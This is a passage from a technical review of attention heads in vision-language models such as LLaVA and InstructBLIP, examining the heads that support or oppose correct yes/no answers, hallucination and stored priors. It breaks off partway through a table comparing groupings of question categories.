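A head that raises or lowers the right answer's score at random can appear on both lists, because sorting questions by the model's answers also sorts them by the head's effect on each question. Suppose the rest of the model favours the right answer by 1 logit on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the head adds or subtracts 0.5 logits at random. The model is then correct on 81% of questions.

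On the questions the model gets wrong, the head pushes in the wrong direction 82% of the time, and its average contribution is −0.32. On the questions the model gets right, the head's average contribution is +0.07. The head therefore appears to oppose the right answer in the first set and support it in the second, although its average over all questions is zero.

Removing this head would raise accuracy from 81% to 84% because the head adds noise. It is as likely to push toward the right answer as toward the wrong one. Removing a head that consistently pushes toward the wrong answer can also raise accuracy, so an increase in accuracy isn't enough to tell the two kinds of head apart.

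### Heads with both signs in the published lists

Wang and colleagues write that overall "both types of heads are mutually exclusive" and take this as a sign of distinct roles. Their printed lists for InstructBLIP contradict this. On questions about colour, four heads (L11.H26, L10.H7, L6.H10 and L10.H23) are on both the helping and hurting lists, whereas two random sets of ten from 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average. L11.H27 is on both lists for material.

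Seven of the ten supporting heads for colour are also on at least one of InstructBLIP's opposing lists. L6.H10 supports the right answer on colour questions, but it is also on six of the seven opposing lists, including the one for colour.

In LLaVA, no head is on both lists for the same kind of question, but four change sign between kinds:

| Head | On the supporting list for | On the opposing list for |
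|---|---|---|
| L0.H11 | Colour, indoor objects, animals, vehicles | Actions, spatial position |
| L26.H11 | Indoor objects, animals, vehicles, actions | Colour |
| L11.H29 | Colour | Material |
| L1.H16 | Actions | Spatial position |

L11.H29 changes sign between two kinds of attribute, and L1.H16 between two kinds of relationship, so a head's sign can change within a single semantic category.

The lists also contain errors. Two of InstructBLIP's supporting lists include L23.H30 twice, and one opposing list has only nine heads. These errors are too small to explain the overlap for colour.

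InstructBLIP's overlaps occur on the two kinds of question it answers least accurately, colour (77.5%) and material (81.4%). Heads that push toward one answer, or push at random, would produce this pattern, because their two scores are closest in size when accuracy is low. But LLaVA is no more accurate on colour, and its lists for colour share no heads.

The lack of overlap in LLaVA is evidence against confidence as the main explanation for its opposing heads, since a head that adds confidence should rank high on both lists. The opposing heads could still be pushing toward one answer, because such a push can have a much larger effect on the incorrect answers. L0.H11 is harder to explain. If it constantly pushed toward one answer, it would be on the opposing list whenever it was on the supporting list, unless it narrowly missed the top ten. It may play different roles in different kinds of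 question, but the lists don't show whether it does, because they give no scores for heads outside the top ten.

### Scoring every head on every question

A better test would score each head on all the questions and group the results by both the true answer and the model's answer. The measure should be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". *BiasGym* (2025) uses a similar measure to classify heads in text models as promoting a biased or an unbiased answer.

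The table shows whether removing a head would raise (+) or lower (−) the logit of "yes" relative to "no":

| What the head does | Correct "yes" | Wrong "no" | Wrong "yes" | Correct "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the right answer | − | − | + | + |
| Misleads on every question | + | + | − | − |
| Misleads only when the model is wrong | 0 | + | − | 0 |
| Pushes toward "yes" | − | − | − | − |
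| Adds confidence or pushes at random | − | + | − | + |

Equation 7 uses only the two middle columns to find opposing heads. In those columns, a head that misleads the model has the same signs as one that adds confidence. The outer columns distinguish the two kinds of head, because removing a head that adds confidence also weakens correct answers.

A researcher could distinguish heads that add confidence from heads that push at random by plotting each head's contribution against the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores with that head removed. A head that adds confidence would push toward the answer the rest of the model already favours. A head that pushes at random would show no relationship between its contribution and that difference, and one that always pushes toward "yes" would make about the same positive contribution whatever the difference.

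Researchers can also use V-SEAM's edited images to test whether a head pushes toward one answer, because each original and its edited version should have opposite right answers. If the head pushes equally hard toward the same answer on both images, it helps on one and hurts on the other, and the effects cancel out when they average the change in logit difference in favour of the right answer. Chan and colleagues similarly count a pair as correct only if both answers are right, which lowers LLaVA's accuracy on Winoground from 53% to 7%.

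The instruction tells the model to answer using "Yes or No", which also allows a quick check. *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (2024) links a preference for "no" in text models to heads that attend more to "No" than to "Yes" in such an instruction. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a score for this difference in attention for each head. Heads with a high score would still need an ablation to confirm their effect.

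### Separating accuracy from a preference for "yes"

Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyze yes/no decisions, has separate measures for how well a model tells the two cases apart and how readily it says "yes". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines them as

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

*H* is how often the model answers "yes" when the correct answer is "yes", *F* is how often it answers "yes" when the correct answer is "no", and *z* is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a negative *c* means a bias toward "yes". A model that always answers "yes" would be right half the time on a balanced set, but its $d'$ would be zero. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) applies these measures to questions about whether two photographs show the same animal.

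Single heads rarely change an answer, so it makes sense to apply the same idea to the logits. One can calculate $d'$ as the distance between the average "yes" minus "no" differences for true "yes" and true "no" questions, divided by the spread within each group. These are invented results for removing different heads:

| Head removed | Average for true "yes" | Average for true "no" | Spread | $d'$ |
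|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Pushes toward "yes" | +1.2 | −2.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Adds confidence | +1.2 | −1.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Pushes at random | +2.0 | −2.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Misleads | +2.4 | −2.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Supports the right answer | +1.2 | −1.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Removing the head that adds confidence produces the same averages as removing the one that supports the right answer. Only the spread shows that the model can still distinguish the cases as well as before when it loses the head that adds confidence.

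Applied to the POPE results, these measures change what the accuracy figures seem to show. Wang and colleagues strengthened the supporting heads and weakened the opposing heads that they had found on GQA, and accuracy on the popular questions rose from 85.8% to 86.6% in LLaVA and from 84.2% to 85.7% in InstructBLIP. Their accuracy and recall figures give the following values, again assuming that half the right answers are "yes":

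| Model | *H* | *F* | $d'$ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, original | 0.767 | 0.051 | 2.36 | 0.45 |
| LLaVA, changed heads | 0.798 | 0.066 | 2.34 | 0.34 |
| InstructBLIP, original | 0.731 | 0.047 | 2.29 | 0.53 |
| InstructBLIP, changed heads | 0.795 | 0.081 | 2.22 | 0.29 |

Both models said "yes" more often, whether or not the object was there. Most of their errors had been wrong "no" answers, so accuracy improved, but $d'$ did not. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) warns that a vision-language model that judges damage to buildings can likewise become more accurate by reporting danger more readily, without discriminating any better.

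The POPE values are approximate, because the published F1 scores for the changed models don't quite match their accuracy and recall. The result also doesn't hold throughout POPE, since LLaVA's $d'$ rose by about 0.15 on questions about randomly chosen objects. A difference of that size needs an error estimate, because *Represented but misread* found that $d'$ changed by 0.14 on average when only the stated share of AI-written texts changed.

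### Open-ended answers

A preference for "yes" has no direct effect on a question such as "What colour is the shirt?" If the shirt is blue and the model tends to say "red", a researcher can measure each head's effect on the difference between the logits of "blue" and "red". A head that misleads the model about the shirt should raise the logit of "red" relative to "blue" here too. A head that makes the model more confident would still widen the lead of whichever colour the model favours, so this test also has to include both correct and incorrect answers.

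Wang and colleagues tested their changed models on open-ended questions from COCOQA. Accuracy on questions about colours, objects and locations rose by 1.1 to 3.0 percentage points across the two models. A shift toward "yes" can't easily explain these gains, so some of the selected heads probably also affect the content of answers. But Wang and colleagues changed many supporting and opposing heads together and didn't compare the results with changes to random heads.

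### Intervals and full distributions

With 1,024 heads and only 38 questions, some heads will seem to oppose the right answer by chance. If a head's effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.05, its average over 38 questions has a standard error of about 0.008. If none of the 1,024 heads had a real effect and their errors were independent, the largest average would typically be about 0.026, or 3.2 standard errors above zero. A 95% interval that allows for testing every head extends about four standard errors either side, instead of the usual two. Chance can't plausibly explain a head that appears on all seven opposing lists, but it could explain several heads that appear on only one.

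The average also doesn't show how an effect is distributed across questions. If removing a head raises the right answer's probability by 0.05 on average, the removal could help a little on every question, or it could raise the probability by 0.50 on one question in ten and have no effect on the rest. In the second case, the head may lower the probability of the right answer only when the question involves a particular object or colour, and those questions would be the place to look for the cause.

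## Why some heads work against the right answer

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for why a head lowers the score of the right answer: it suppresses a word that the model is too confident about, it favours what is usually true over what the image shows, it promotes objects that aren't in the image, or it attends to the wrong part of the image. The most detailed evidence is for heads that suppress a word, but it comes from a small text model.

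### Holding back a copied word

The idea that some heads work against the right answer began with GPT-2 small. On the name-completion task, a few heads copy the right name from earlier in the sentence to the output, while L10.H7 and L11.H10 lower that name's score. Earlier research called such heads negative name movers, and they seemed puzzling because they consistently pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

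*Copy Suppression* explains L10.H7 by what it does in ordinary text, which takes three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. L10.H7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

L10.H7 likewise lowers the logit of the right name, because that name has already appeared and other heads predict it. This works against the right answer on this task only because the copied name is always the right one.

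Such a head can improve a model's predictions even if it usually lowers the score of the right word. Suppose there are only two candidates, a copied word and another word. The model favours the copied word by *d* logits, which gives it a probability *p*, and the copied word is right in a fraction *f* of cases. The average loss, which training tries to reduce, is

$$L = -f \log p - (1-f)\log(1-p), \qquad \frac{dL}{dd} = p - f$$

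Lowering *d* therefore reduces the loss whenever the model is overconfident, meaning that *p* is greater than *f*. If *p* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.7, the loss is 0.76. A head that lowers *d* by 1.35 brings *p* down to 0.7 and the loss down to 0.61, even though it lowers the score of the right word in 70% of cases.

*Copy Suppression* checks this account against the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. For 95.7% of tokens, a prediction of the token makes the head attend to it more than to any other. The paper then deletes everything the head does except lowering the logits of strongly predicted tokens that it attends to, which preserves 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output in ordinary web text. It remains unclear why training produces such heads and what determines how strongly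 they act in a given context.

The effect of a head of this kind depends on the heads it opposes. When researchers removed the three heads that copy the name, L10.H7 and L11.H10 had much less copying to counteract, so they suppressed the name less. This weakening accounted for 39% of the self-repair by later heads.

Something similar could happen in LLaVA, because the instruction to answer using "Yes or No" already contains both answers. But Wang and colleagues would usually miss a head that holds back the favoured answer, because they look for opposing heads using only questions the model gets wrong. On those questions, holding back the favoured answer helps the right one.

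The exception is a head that subtracts more from the right answer's lead than the rest of the model gives it. If the rest of the model puts the right answer ahead by 0.3 logits and the head lowers that lead by 0.5, the head causes the mistake and removing it corrects the answer. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether any of their opposing heads does this.

Golovanevsky and colleagues describe a head in BLIP, L5.H3, as performing "object suppression". It attends away from the parts of the image that match a word in the question and attends strongly to outlier patches, which are uninformative parts of the image that receive very high attention from the average head. On photographs of faces, it instead reduces attention to these patches.

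L5.H3's name describes where the head attends, not its effect on the answer. Golovanevsky and colleagues selected it because restoring its original output moved the logits strongly toward the right answer. It therefore appears to be a supporting head, and it is not evidence that copy suppression occurs in vision-language models.

### What is usually true and what the image shows

If a photograph shows a blue strawberry, a head that promotes "red" works against the right answer when the question asks for the strawberry's colour, but supports it when the question asks what colour strawberries usually are.

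Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, tested five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters on 469 images of everyday objects in unusual colours. They asked each model for the object's visible colour and its usual colour. The models named the visible colour correctly at least 86% of the time, but the usual colour only 18% to 56% of the time, because they tended to report the colour in the image instead. In this test, stored knowledge more often had too little influence than too much.

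To find the heads involved, Lietzow and colleagues ran each model on the same image with both questions and swapped one head's output at the last position between the runs. They called a head "promoting" if the swap moved the logit difference between the two colours strongly toward that of the run its output came from, and "suppressing" if it moved the difference the other way. Between 2.5% and 4.8% of heads fell into one of these groups, mostly in the second half of the model. They then set each group's outputs to zero and counted how many answers switched to the other colour:

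| Model | Promoting heads removed, usual colour asked | Promoting heads removed, visible colour asked | Suppressing heads removed, usual colour asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 84.9% | 1.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 68.4% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 75.0% | 7.5% | 6.2% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 95.9% | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 88.7% | 1.7% | 6.2% |

The models clearly need the promoting heads to answer from stored knowledge. These heads support the right answer when the question asks for an object's usual colour. The results don't show whether they oppose the right answer when the question is about the image. Lietzow and colleagues kept only examples for which the model answered both questions correctly, and they counted only answers that switched. A head could therefore have lowered the model's confidence in "blue" on every image without affecting the count. The filter removed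 cases in which a model called a blue strawberry red, and those are the obvious ones to check.

The "suppressing" heads don't behave like opposing heads either. Removing a head that opposes the usual colour should strengthen that answer, but removing the "suppressing" heads in Qwen-VL 3B switched 19% of the answers to the visible colour. Some of these switches may come from general damage caused by setting outputs to zero. In any case, a negative effect in a swap between two questions doesn't mean that a head works against the right answer.

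The promoting heads aren't specific to colour. Lietzow and colleagues repeated the search with other odd images, such as a snowplow clearing sand, and again found 66 of the 74 promoting heads across the five models. This second test had only 17 to 33 examples per model.

In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the selected heads attend to the image about 19 to 24 percentage points less on average when the question asks for an object's usual colour. Only a few of them, in late layers, write the colour directly into the residual stream.

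The method changes the question but not the image, so it could also select heads that only respond to the wording. When Lietzow and colleagues changed the image instead, removing the promoting heads switched the answer about the visible colour in 1.8% to 40.6% of cases, depending on the model. This suggests that in some models, reporting what the image shows also depends on a limited set of heads.

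*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence of opposition. The researchers showed LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma3-12B images of impossible or unlikely scenes and had the models complete a sentence. One image shows a wolf howling at the sun, and the sentence is "The wolf is howling at the", where the usual word is "moon" but "sun" fits the picture. The researchers decoded each head's output at the last position to see which word it favoured, then selected 20 heads that favoured the usual word and 20 that favoured the word from the image.

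In LLaVA-NeXT, the heads that favoured the word from the image gave 61% of their attention to the image, compared with 29% for those that favoured the usual word and 22% for the average head. Ortu and colleagues weakened attention to the image in the heads that favoured the word from the image, and strengthened attention to the text in those that favoured the usual word. This raised the share of examples in which LLaVA-NeXT preferred the usual word from 27% to 74%, while the reverse change lowered it to 16%. The same changes to 100 random heads made little difference.

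If the right answer is what the picture shows, the 20 heads that favour "moon" are opposing heads, and it is understandable why they oppose it. But Ortu and colleagues changed both groups together, so the result doesn't show how much each group contributes. They also selected only heads that write a word directly, which would miss most of the heads that Lietzow and colleagues found.

These results may have little relevance to ordinary photographs, which mostly show what is usually true. Ortu and colleagues weakened how strongly the heads that favour the image attend to it, then tested the models on the POPE questions about objects. Accuracy didn't change, although removing the image reduced it to chance. They conclude that these heads matter mainly when the image conflicts with stored knowledge. A more relevant test for opposing heads would be to weaken the heads that favour the usual word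 and check whether accuracy on ordinary questions improves.

A head that favours what is usually true could still appear on the lists for some kinds of question. It would help with "Is the banana yellow?" when the banana is ripe and hurt when it is green. It should have much less effect on questions about spatial position, such as "Is the man right of the horse?", which have no usual answer. But L29.H11, L30.H11 and L31.H11 work against the right answer on both spatial position and colour, so stored knowledge about objects is unlikely to be the main reason they do so.

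### Promoting objects that aren't in the image

Object hallucination means that a model mentions something the image doesn't contain, such as an oven in a kitchen without one. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, looked for the heads involved in LLaVA-1.5-7B:

1. They had the model describe 200 photographs and used the dataset's object labels to mark each object it mentioned as real or hallucinated.
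2. They ranked all 1,024 heads by how much their attention to the image fell around hallucinated objects compared with real ones.
3. They removed heads one at a time, including some from outside the top of the ranking, and measured the change in the log probability of the hallucinated words.
4. They kept the 32 heads with the largest effect, which came from 19 layers.

They then changed the model in two ways. They retrained parts of these 32 heads to prefer human captions over the model's own captions with hallucinated objects. They also added a controller that lowers the logits of object words when the heads attend too little to the image. If *g* is the average share of their attention that goes to the image, the controller adds

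$$10 \times \min(0,\; g - 0.08)$$

to the logit of every object word. The penalty starts when *g* falls below 8% and can't exceed 0.8 logits.

The results for 400 other photographs were:

| Change to the model | Captions with a hallucinated object | Hallucinated share of objects mentioned | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 15.6% | 61 |
| Controller only | 31.0% | 14.1% | 62 |
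| Retraining only | 26.5% | 10.4% | 28 |
| Both | 23.0% | 9.6% | 30 |

The reduction with both changes is too large to be due to chance, but the captions are also half as long and mention 70% of the real objects, down from 78%. Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge this and repeat the test with different length limits. At a limit of 128 tokens, 51% of the original model's captions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 21.5% after both changes.

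Most of that difference disappears when the captions are of similar length. With a limit of 64 tokens, the original model wrote about 50 words per caption, and 28% of its captions contained a hallucinated object. With a limit of 128 tokens, the changed model wrote about 44 words per caption, and 21.5% of its captions contained one. Of the objects mentioned, 10.7% were hallucinated in the original model's captions and 9.2% in the changed model's. The comparison isn't perfect, because the 64-token limit cut off many of the original model's captions, but it suggests a much smaller improvement in accuracy than the headline figures do.

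To test whether the choice of heads mattered, Sandhu and colleagues retrained a random set with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set. On 200 photographs, 40% of captions still contained a hallucinated object, about the same as without retraining. Retraining the selected heads lowered the figure to 10%. The choice of heads therefore affects what retraining can achieve, but this doesn't show that the selected heads caused the hallucinations in the original model, because retraining can give a head a new function. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the same kind of retraining reduced hallucinated captions by 75% on these photographs but by only 28% on the 400 in the table.

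The selected heads might even be supporting heads. Their attention to the image falls when the model hallucinates, and the controller uses low attention as a warning sign. This would make sense if the heads normally bring in evidence from the image and the model predicts words without it when they stop. Removing an opposing head should make the hallucinated word less likely, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

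The effect on real objects matters too. A head that promotes object words in general would have a large effect on hallucinated words without being a special cause of hallucination. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* (2026) allows for this by comparing the two kinds of word:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{H}} \Delta P_h(y_t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{N}} \Delta P_h(y_t)$$

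Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of hallucinated words, $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of other words, and $\Delta P_h(y_t)$ is the change in a word's probability when head *h* is removed. A head that affects both kinds of word equally gets a score of zero.

Ignoring the image doesn't seem to be enough to make a head harmful. SPIN, an existing method, weakens whichever heads attend least to the image as the model writes each word. In tests by Sandhu and colleagues, the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose slightly when captions were limited to 64 or 80 tokens, and fell from 51% to 47.5% when the limit was 128. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

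A hallucination may also arise without any single harmful head. In examples from *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B attend to different objects from one another when the model produces a hallucinated word. Each head could represent a real object correctly, and the mistake could arise when the model combines their outputs.

The paper's attention-based intervention also shows that a method can easily remove real objects from captions along with hallucinated ones. At a moderate setting, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 53% to 25%, while the F1 score, which combines accuracy and coverage of objects, barely changed (76.7 to 76.1). At the next setting, that share fell to 1%, but F1 dropped to 49.3.

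The term "hallucination head" describes a head's effect on the output, which can have different causes. Sandhu and colleagues summarize 2025 work by Yang and colleagues that found such heads in middle and later layers and linked them to too much attention to text. A head like this might promote "oven" because kitchens usually have ovens, which would be another case of stored knowledge overriding the image. A different head might promote "oven" because it attends to a cupboard and misclassifies it.

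### Looking at the wrong part of the image

Wang and colleagues suggest that opposing heads look at distracting parts of the image. They measured how much of each head's attention fell inside the bounding box of the object in question, and averaged the results over the ten supporting and ten opposing heads:

| Questions | Heads | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Supporting | 83.8% | 79.2% |
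| Animals | Opposing | 7.1% | 8.5% |
| Actions | Supporting | 87.0% | 85.4% |
| Actions | Opposing | 15.6% | 13.9% |

These differences are very large, but their meaning depends on how Wang and colleagues calculated the shares. They divided the attention inside the box by the "total attention mass", but did not say whether this includes attention to text. If it does, the supporting heads for animals must give at least 84% of their attention to the image, which would be surprising because the heads that Ortu and colleagues found to favour the image in LLaVA-NeXT gave it only 61%. If the total covers only the image, a head that gives 98% of its attention to the text could still score 84%, provided that 84% of the remaining 2% falls inside the box.

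The size of the box matters as well. A head that spread its attention evenly over the image would score 60% if the animal filled 60% of the photograph and 10% if it filled 10%. Ortu and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the average attention per patch on the object by the average attention per patch on the background. A value of 1 means no preference for either. Applied to the LLaVA figures for animals, and assuming boxes of the same size in every photograph, this gives:

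| Share of the image inside the box | Supporting heads | Opposing heads |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 12 | 0.18 |
| 60% | 3.4 | 0.05 |

The supporting heads' attention favours the object in every row, so box size can't explain the difference between the groups. But the opposing heads' apparent behaviour does depend on box size. Their attention seems nearly unrelated to the object's location when the boxes are small, and strongly directed away from it when they are large. Ortu and colleagues include random heads for comparison. In Gemma3, these had a median of 0.92, while the heads that favour the image had a median of 4.41. A similar baseline for LLaVA would show whether the opposing heads differ from ordinary heads.

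The measurement also doesn't clearly apply to every question and model. The right answer to about half the animal questions is "no", and a photograph without a dog has no bounding box for a dog. The results must therefore cover only the "yes" questions or use boxes around other objects. InstructBLIP's language model receives extracted features instead of image patches. Each feature can combine information from the whole image, so a box doesn't correspond to a set of tokens, and Wang and colleagues don't explain how they matched boxes to tokens.

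Even if a perfect measurement showed that opposing heads attend to other places, it wouldn't show that this makes them oppose the right answer. BLIP's L5.H3 attends away from the relevant object and still seems to support the right answer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Golovanevsky and colleagues found that the heads most important across tasks didn't link the answer to the relevant part of the image, but mainly reduced attention to outlier patches and spread it over the rest. The two research groups studied different questions and selected different heads, but this finding makes it hard to argue that a head must attend to the object to be useful.

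L0.H11 is the top supporting head for questions about animals in LLaVA, but it works against the right answer on actions and spatial position. In layer 0, the vector at the last position represents only the prompt's final token, which is the same for every question, so the way L0.H11 divides its attention from that position among the parts of a photograph can't depend on the question. If Wang and colleagues measured attention at the last position, the head attends to the same parts of the photograph whether it helps or hurts.

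The opposing heads could also be attending to the background because it contains little information. Wang and colleagues mention grass and walls as typical targets. If these areas contain outlier patches, a head that attends to them might write nearly the same vector for every image. The head would then push toward the same answer each time, which would hurt some predictions even though nothing in the background was misleading.

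Changing the image can test whether the places a head attends to affect the answer. Ortu and colleagues zeroed out the 10% to 30% of image patches that received the most attention from the heads favouring the image. This greatly increased LLaVA-NeXT's preference for the usual word, while zeroing out random patches had little effect. The result shows that the patches affected the answer, but the effect may have come partly through other heads, which could no longer read the patches either. A more precise test for opposing heads would block only their attention to the background and leave the patches available to every other head.

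### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different result when a researcher changes the image, the question or the rest of the model. These are possible tests for a single opposing head, using the difference between the logits of "yes" and "no":

| Explanation | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back the favoured answer | Remove earlier heads that support that answer | The head's opposition shrinks or disappears |
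| It favours what is usually true | Ask "Is the strawberry red?" and "Is it blue?" about a red and a blue strawberry | It pushes toward "yes" for red and "no" for blue, whatever the image shows |
| It promotes absent objects | Ask about objects that are present and objects that are absent | It pushes toward "yes" more strongly for absent objects |
| It reads the wrong region | Block its attention to the background | The opposition disappears |
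| It always pushes toward one answer | Change the image and the question | The push hardly changes |

Blocking a head's attention to the background also increases its attention to everything else, so this experiment needs a control that blocks an equal amount of attention to another part of the input. When a head promotes absent objects, a further test is needed to determine whether stored knowledge or something in the image causes this.

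L31.H11 would be a good head to start with. It is on all seven opposing lists for LLaVA. It is also in the last layer, so it can affect the answer only through what it writes at the last position, either directly or through the final MLP block. A single normal run per question would give its direct contribution to "yes" minus "no". If the contribution is nearly constant, the head pushes toward one answer. If it changes sign to oppose whichever answer the rest of the model favours, the head probably makes the model less confident in its answers. If it depends on the photograph, the next step would be to block the head's attention to different parts of the image.

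## Comparing the heads used for objects, attributes and relationships

A head could support or oppose the right answer for one kind of question or for many. Wang and colleagues claim that supporting heads are specific to a category and opposing heads are widely shared. Their lists of heads support the direction of this claim, but in LLaVA, three heads account for most of the contrast between the two groups.

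### The questions and the shared heads

The lists for both models cover seven kinds of question. LLaVA's opposing lists depend only on the questions it answered incorrectly, so the last column below gives the approximate number of these, calculated from its accuracy.

| Category | Kind of question | Example | Questions | LLaVA's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Colour | "Is the shirt blue?" | 1,500 | 358 |
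| Attributes | Material | "Is the chair made of wood?" | 1,300 | 275 |
| Objects | Indoor items | "Is there a mirror in this picture?" | 2,092 | 339 |
| Objects | Animals | "Is there a dog in this picture?" | 1,070 | 38 |
| Objects | Vehicles | "Is there a bike in this picture?" | 1,740 | 169 |
| Relationships | Actions | "Is the woman holding the skis?" | 2,995 | 353 |
| Relationships | Spatial position | "Is the man right of the horse?" | 1,950 | 432 |

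Wang and colleagues name these heads as the ones each category shares:

| Model and category | Supporting | Opposing |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, attributes | L16.H1, L15.H7, L22.H11 | L31.H11, L30.H11, L29.H11 |
| LLaVA, objects | L0.H11, L26.H11, L11.H7 | L31.H11, L30.H11, L29.H11, L12.H2, L7.H2, L9.H27 |
| LLaVA, relationships | L13.H8, L14.H15 | L31.H11, L30.H11, L29.H11, L0.H11 |
| InstructBLIP, attributes | L11.H27, L6.H30 | L0.H30, L10.H23, L6.H7, L6.H10, L7.H2, L30.H30 |
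| InstructBLIP, objects | L11.H28, L7.H20, L23.H30, L12.H31 | L0.H30, L6.H10, L10.H9, L30.H30, L12.H25 |
| InstructBLIP, relationships | L23.H16, L15.H22, L31.H19, L11.H5, L9.H28, L7.H19, L8.H28 | L12.H25, L10.H12, L6.H27, L30.H30 |

The categories overlap more than this table suggests. The table includes a head under a category only if it is on the list for every kind of question in that category, and no supporting head meets that condition for two categories. L26.H11, for example, supports the right answer on all three kinds of object question and on actions, but it appears only under objects because it isn't on the supporting list for spatial position. Of the 21 supporting heads in the table, 12 are also on a supporting list from another category.

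Wang and colleagues note that L11.H28 and L23.H30 recur in InstructBLIP and suggest that they may be "universal positive heads". Each appears on four of the seven lists of supporting heads, as do L11.H5 and L7.H19. No supporting head in either model appears on more than four.

### Counting the overlaps

A fuller comparison uses all the lists in the paper's appendix. If $T_a$ and $T_b$ are the sets of heads listed for two kinds of question, their overlap is

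$$O(a,b) = |T_a \cap T_b|$$

For example, LLaVA's supporting lists for colour and material share L15.H7, L16.H1 and L22.H11, so their overlap is 3. The average overlap expected by chance is 10 × 10 / 1,024, or about 0.1.

The seven kinds of question form 21 pairs, five within a category and 16 between categories. The next two tables give the overlap for every pair, with supporting heads above the diagonal and opposing heads below it. Bold numbers are for pairs within a category. Wang and colleagues did not publish these counts or the averages that follow, which were calculated from the printed lists.

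| LLaVA | Colour | Material | Indoor | Animals | Vehicles | Actions | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | – | **3** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Material | **3** | – | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Indoor | 4 | 4 | – | **3** | **3** | 1 | 0 |
| Animals | 3 | 3 | **6** | – | **6** | 1 | 0 |
| Vehicles | 3 | 3 | **8** | **6** | – | 1 | 0 |
| Actions | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | – | **2** |
| Spatial | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | **4** | – |

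| InstructBLIP | Colour | Material | Indoor | Animals | Vehicles | Actions | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | – | **2** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Material | **6** | – | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Indoor | 3 | 4 | – | **5** | **4** | 1 | 2 |
| Animals | 4 | 5 | **5** | – | **4** | 1 | 2 |
| Vehicles | 4 | 5 | **6** | **7** | – | 3 | 4 |
| Actions | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | – | **7** |
| Spatial | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | **4** | – |

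Averaging over pairs gives:

| Lists | Same category | Different categories |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, supporting | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| LLaVA, opposing | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| InstructBLIP, supporting | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| InstructBLIP, opposing | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Expected by chance | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The repeated and missing entries in InstructBLIP's lists hardly affect this comparison. Counting each repeated head once leaves three heads missing in all. Even if those three heads appeared in as many of the other lists as possible, the averages would be at most 5.0 and 1.9 for supporting heads, and 5.8 and 4.4 for opposing heads.

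The distribution of heads across layers doesn't explain the overlaps either. Choosing LLaVA's supporting heads at random, while keeping the number in each layer unchanged, would give an expected overlap of 0.27 within categories and 0.13 between them.

So the claim holds in direction for both models. Supporting lists from the same category share three or four times as many heads as lists from different categories, while opposing lists from the same category share only about 1.5 times as many. But different categories also have some supporting heads in common. Their supporting lists share about 8 times as many heads as expected by chance in LLaVA, and about 15 times as many in InstructBLIP.

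Two lists for the same kind of question might not match perfectly, so it isn't clear how high the overlap between different kinds could be. If the heads were ranked separately on two halves of the colour questions, perhaps only six of the top ten would be the same. An overlap of 3 between colour and material would then be high. Wang and colleagues repeated their search on random samples of 10% to 50% of the questions, ten times for each sample size. They report the model's accuracy after changing the heads they found, but not how many of the heads stayed the same from one search to the next. The agreement could be quite low for LLaVA's opposing heads on animals, which depend on only 38 errors.

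### How well the categories fit

Averages can hide categories whose members share no more heads with each other than with members of other categories. In InstructBLIP, the supporting list for material shares two heads with the list for colour, but it also shares two with each of the other five lists, so there is no sign of a common set of heads for attributes. Vehicles share four supporting heads with spatial position, as many as with indoor items or animals. By contrast, the two relationship lists, actions and spatial position, share seven of their ten supporting heads but only four opposing heads.

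Of the five pairs within categories, three are for objects, one is for attributes (colour and material) and one is for relationships. Adding size, shape and comparisons such as "Is the dog bigger than the cat?" would show whether "attribute" and "relationship" are useful categories for heads or whether these particular pairs happen to be similar.

One can still check whether the three categories fit the lists better than other groupings do. There are 105 ways to divide seven kinds of question into one group of three and two groups of two. For each grouping, one adds up the overlaps within the groups:

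| Lists | Total for the actual categories | Best total for any other grouping |
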